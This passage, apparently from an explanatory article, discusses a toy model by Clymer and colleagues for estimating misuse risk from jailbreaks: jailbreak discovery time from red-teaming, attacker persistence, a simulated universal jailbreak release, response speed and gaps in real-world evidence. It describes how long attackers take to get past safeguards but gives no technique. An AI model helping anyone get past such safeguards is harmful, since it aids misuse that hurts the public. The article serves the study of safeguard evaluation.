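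The increase from ten minutes to seven hours therefore has almost no effect in this example if one jailbreak works for the whole project. The delay deters someone who wants a quick answer, but it is small compared with a month of work. If a novice needed ten times as long as AISI's expert, the share who finished would drop to about 27%, a more useful but far from complete reduction. Patches and bans could matter more than the initial search because they make the attacker spend time regaining access.

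Most of the model's inputs don't come from red-teaming.

| Input | Where it comes from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get past safeguards, *E*(*r*) | Red-teaming | Evidence that testers behave like real attackers |
| Requests per day, and success without safeguards | Expert estimates informed by capability tests | Observations of complete attempts |
| How long attackers persist, *f*(*t*) | Expert judgement | Records of people who gave up |
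| Attempts per year, *a* | Expert judgement | A count that includes undetected attempts |
| Damage per success, *D* | Expert judgement | Enough past cases to calculate an average |

The risk estimate is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage. If experts' estimates of each differ by a factor of ten, the risk estimates can differ by a factor of 100, however carefully the developer measured the jailbreak time. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer can choose pessimistic values to be safe, but overly pessimistic values would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

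They also used the model to simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. But the simulation assumes the release attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic for a jailbreak that anyone can read about online.

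A month would also be too slow for many cyberattacks. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, the criminals were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

Even a precise risk estimate would need an agreed limit for comparison. Bengio and colleagues report that developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

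If open-weight models already give attackers similar help, the risk without the developer's system is higher, so that system appears to add less. The developer's safety case could then become easier to make because the alternatives had become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small additions can accumulate into a large total risk.

### The missing measurements

The 2026 edition finds that evidence on safeguards in real use is limited, and this applies to nearly every step of the deterrence argument. Bengio attributed the gap partly to how quickly developers build and release new models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data. The 2026 edition adds that researchers need better access to data on how people use deployed systems.

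Developers could get some evidence about misuse by comparing the number of harmful requests before and after they strengthen a safeguard. But a fall could mean that people gave up, went to another company or learned to avoid detection. If companies shared data, they could identify some of the people who switched. Anthropic already shares some details of attackers. Nobody would have a similar record of people who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own computers.
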